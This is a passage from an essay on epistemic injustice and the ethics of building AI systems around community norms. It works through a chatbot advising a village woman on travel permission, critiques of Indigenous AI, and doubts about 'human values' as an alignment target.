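The philosopher Miranda Fricker described two ways of wronging people as sources of knowledge. In testimonial injustice, prejudice makes a listener believe someone less than they deserve. In hermeneutical injustice, people can't make sense of an experience, or explain it to others, because their society has no shared words for it. Her best-known example is Carmita Wood, an American who left her university job in the 1970s because a professor kept molesting her. Wood struggled to explain why she had left and was refused unemployment benefit. Women who met to discuss her case and others like it came up with the term "sexual harassment".

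A woman whose in-laws decide when she may use a phone might, like Wood, be sure that something is wrong but have no name for it. A campaign group may be able to help her name it, as Wood's supporters did, but it may also replace her account with the terms its donors use. An annotator has a smaller version of this problem if she thinks an answer slights her mother-in-law and the form has boxes only for clarity and accuracy. The elder usually has the words already, but the listeners don't know them. Critics of Fricker have pointed out that marginalised people are often in this position with more powerful listeners. Bird's trouble with *durrkmirri* was of this kind, and teaching the community new vocabulary would not have helped.

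People may also keep quiet about things they have the words for. The philosopher Kristie Dotson uses the term "testimonial smothering" for speakers holding something back because they expect listeners to misunderstand it. Some African Americans, for example, avoid discussing domestic violence in front of people who might take it as proof of a stereotype about Black men. For the same reason, a village woman might not tell a foreign researcher that she resents having to ask permission to go out, and her silence would then look like agreement with the elders.

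### From what people expect to what a system should do

Suppose a collector overcomes these difficulties and establishes that people in a village expect a guest to refuse the first offer of food. More interviews can't settle whether a chatbot should advise guests to refuse, because interviews show only what people expect. Getting from that expectation to advice requires a principle, such as that visitors should follow local manners when this hurts nobody.

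Hardly anyone would object to that principle for manners. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, are among the harsher critics of fitting AI to whatever people happen to value, but even they want it to adapt to local conventions and respect differences on which neither side is plainly wrong. They call it incompetent to give advice that ignores a culture's reliance on family in old age. They rule out adapting to values that conflict with fixed minimum standards of factual accuracy, competence, honesty and lawfulness. Most of the norms that people described to Bird, or in the Bududa discussions, would easily meet those standards.

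Some widespread norms are much harder to accommodate. Kazeev and Phan cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think a child can't be brought up properly without physical punishment. They add that this is not peculiar to poor countries or villages. In a European survey, 68% agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. A developer would therefore be unwise to promise to act on every norm it collects.

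### Permission to travel

In an invented village, the elders tell an interviewer that a woman needs her husband's or father's permission to travel. Several women tell a second interviewer, in private, that they disagree. Later, a 24-year-old wife from the village asks a chatbot whether she can take the bus to the city by herself to see her sister's new baby.

The elders may have been right about the norm even though the women disagree. A woman can reject a rule and still know that her neighbours will hold her to it. But it is also possible that most of the village privately rejects the rule and each person wrongly supposes that the others support it, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. In that case, a chatbot that repeated the rule would help to sustain it against most villagers' wishes. Researchers can't tell which of these is true from the elders' statement alone, but it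 would help to ask many people in private what they think of the rule and what they believe others think.

A moral relativist holds that acts are right or wrong only by the standards of some community, but relativism doesn't determine which community's standards count. The obvious relativist design would tell the woman to ask her husband, but she is also a citizen of a country whose law may let her travel freely, and one of the village's younger women, who may have standards of their own. Relativism also doesn't imply that outsiders should defer to the elders. A developer in California could ignore them and be right by Californian standards. As the philosopher Bernard Williams argued, the rule that everyone should respect other societies' norms is itself a rule for everyone, so a relativist can't consistently rely on it.

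A universalist thinks that some moral claims hold everywhere, and would want the chatbot to tell the woman that she needs nobody's permission. The UN convention on discrimination against women supports this, since it requires states to give women and men the same legal rights of movement. Kazeev and Phan's floor helps the universalist less, because they anchor it in things that can be checked against something other than opinion, and they say that gender roles have no such anchor. A chatbot could state the permission rule accurately, honestly and, in some countries, lawfully. To reject the rule, a universalist needs a claim about women's rights, which is the kind of claim the floor was meant to avoid.

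The universalist also has a good practical reason to want the system to include the norm as information, though not to endorse it. If the chatbot tells the woman only that she is free to go, and her husband beats her when she comes home, the advice was bad even though the principle was right. She needs to know how people are likely to react, and perhaps that other women avoid trouble by travelling with a cousin.

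Someone who puts fair procedure first would ask how the village came to have the rule. If the women had no part in making it and can't safely object, the elders' word doesn't settle the matter. The remedy would be a discussion in which women could speak among themselves and vote in secret, with a chance to revisit the result later. There may be too little time for this, since the bus leaves on Thursday. The elders may also regard their own authority as the fair procedure, in which case insisting on a secret vote overrules them. Kazeev and Phan object that people can follow a procedure and still endorse a bad norm. If 60% of the women voted to keep the rule, it is doubtful that the result would bind the other 40%.

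In practice, people holding any of the three positions could probably accept the same answer to her question. The chatbot could tell her what the law allows, how her family might react and where she could get help, and leave the decision to her. This isn't neutral, because the elders deny that the decision is hers, but there is a good reason to prefer it. After a frank answer she can still ask her husband, whereas a chatbot that told her only to ask him would have withheld information she needed to decide for herself.

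The compromise fails once the system acts as well as advises. An AI agent that books bus tickets must either book hers or wait for her husband's approval, and if he asks it to track her phone, it must either do so or refuse. A developer can be willing to describe a norm without being committed to enforcing it, and enforcing this one against an adult who objects would need a much stronger justification than an interview with the elders.

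It is also hard to record disagreement safely. In a settlement of 50 people there may be only 15 adult women, and a note that "some women disagree" could prompt others to guess who they are. Leaving the note out misrepresents the village. If the collectors keep it in a separate file that the elders can't see, the community no longer controls all the data about it. Pooling answers from several villages hides individuals better, but the villages must be willing. When accuracy, community control and the women's safety conflict, safety should come first, even if the record is less complete.

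### Running Horse Collin and Coyne

Some critics think the whole enterprise can't work. Yvette Running Horse Collin, an Oglala Lakota scholar, wrote in a 2026 editorial in *Science* that there "cannot be an indigenous AI within the current AI framework". The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes the editorial at length to attack it in *Is indigenous science really science?* (2026).

Besides the shortage of written material, Running Horse Collin gives three reasons. First, Indigenous languages express several connected principles at once, which nobody can currently translate into the "linear world" of Western science. Second, AI models use Western concepts as the standard, so they would assess Indigenous concepts by how closely those match Western ones. Third, and most important, research in Lakota science has to begin with the ethical purpose of preserving all life. A model gives statistically likely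 answers, but for her there is "no 'right answer'" until somebody has decided what the answer is for. In an earlier paper, Afraid of Bear and Running Horse Collin describe Lakota science as developed communally over thousands of years, with sustainability and ecological balance among its goals.

The point about translation seems too strong as a general claim, since a few sentences of English can explain even *durrkmirri* well enough to prevent the worst mistakes. The tendency to measure everything against Western ideas is real, but it comes from the training data and the people who rate answers, and both can change. Her argument about purpose is the best of the three. A general chatbot answers almost anyone who asks, which breaks a rule that people should receive knowledge only for a proper purpose, however accurate the answer is.

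A system that a community runs for itself could follow such a rule by asking why someone wants to know and sometimes refusing to answer. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) describe Indigenous researchers and organisations that are already adapting AI to their own priorities and ways of knowing. These projects are evidence against her claim if "the current AI framework" means the technology as such. If it means large commercial models, the projects don't contradict her, and she may well be right.

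Coyne rejects the idea of a separate Indigenous science. He accepts that Indigenous people made valuable discoveries, such as cinchona bark for fevers, but thinks that folk observations enter science only when somebody tests them properly. Edward Jenner did this with the English milkmaids' belief that cowpox protected them from smallpox. Many traditional remedies fail, and Coyne cites a 2009 news report that the American government had spent $2.5 billion over ten years testing alternative treatments and found that almost none worked. He also says that untested folk beliefs can't count as knowledge, which is hard to reconcile with his description of the cinchona discovery as knowledge that Indigenous people had acquired.

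Little of this dispute about science bears on norms, whoever is right. No clinical trial could show that outsiders should call Dean Yibarbuk "Bulanj" when they are out on the land. Asking people there is a good way for a researcher to test whether they hold the rule. Coyne complains that Indigenous "ways of knowing" mix facts with ethics and religion, but that mixture is an advantage for someone trying to learn a community's ethics.

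His argument does apply when a norm rests on a factual claim. In some places older women tell new mothers to throw away their first milk because it is dirty. The milk is good for the baby, and a chatbot should say so politely, no matter who disagrees. But in the Hindi question from Samiksha, the older women were right about early breastfeeding and the hospital was apparently wrong. A system has to check each such claim rather than decide in advance to believe elders or doctors.

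### Doubts about "human values"

Other sceptics doubt that "human values" is a usable target for anyone's AI. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 much-cited papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values. It found that 79% of the papers never defined or described values, 82% used people's preferences as a substitute, and 91% didn't name any group whose values they meant. These figures are approximate, since two readers of the same paper agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined values and 80% on whether it named a group. Even so, much of this research clearly doesn't specify the values it aims at.

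In *Culture in the Code*, the anthropologist Schmer-Galunder (2026) argues that preferences are a poor substitute for values, because values arise from what people do together. Her example is Clifford Geertz's account of cockfights in Bali, where a man might bet a large part of his yearly income at even odds on a bird that was clearly going to lose. A program that inferred his values from his bets would label him a bad gambler, when he was showing loyalty and saving face. She wants the communities concerned, rather than anthropologists, to have the authority to decide what such acts mean. She writes that her own discipline spent its early decades describing colonised peoples in categories they hadn't chosen, and that AI research is now roughly where anthropology was in 1920.

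*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) separates three difficulties: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want, and keeping up when that changes. The paper proposes judging a system against a stated target that somebody can test, rather than against human values in general. This would suit small communities. A target such as "reflects Yasawan values" is too vague to check, but if the target were "answers questions about funerals as the people at the March meeting agreed, until they meet again next year", those people could listen to the answers and correct them.

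The interview date matters because spoken norms can change without anyone announcing it, as people stop enforcing one rule and start to care about another, while the recording stays the same. By the time a chatbot quotes a grandfather, the granddaughter who was twelve when the interviewer came may be running the household. Schmer-Galunder's larger worry is that AI may damage the practices that give values their meaning. If a chatbot has learned to give the advice a young man would seek from his mother's brother, he may think the visit unnecessary, and after a few years the uncle may have had little practice in giving advice. Sending the young man to his uncle would leave the custom in place.
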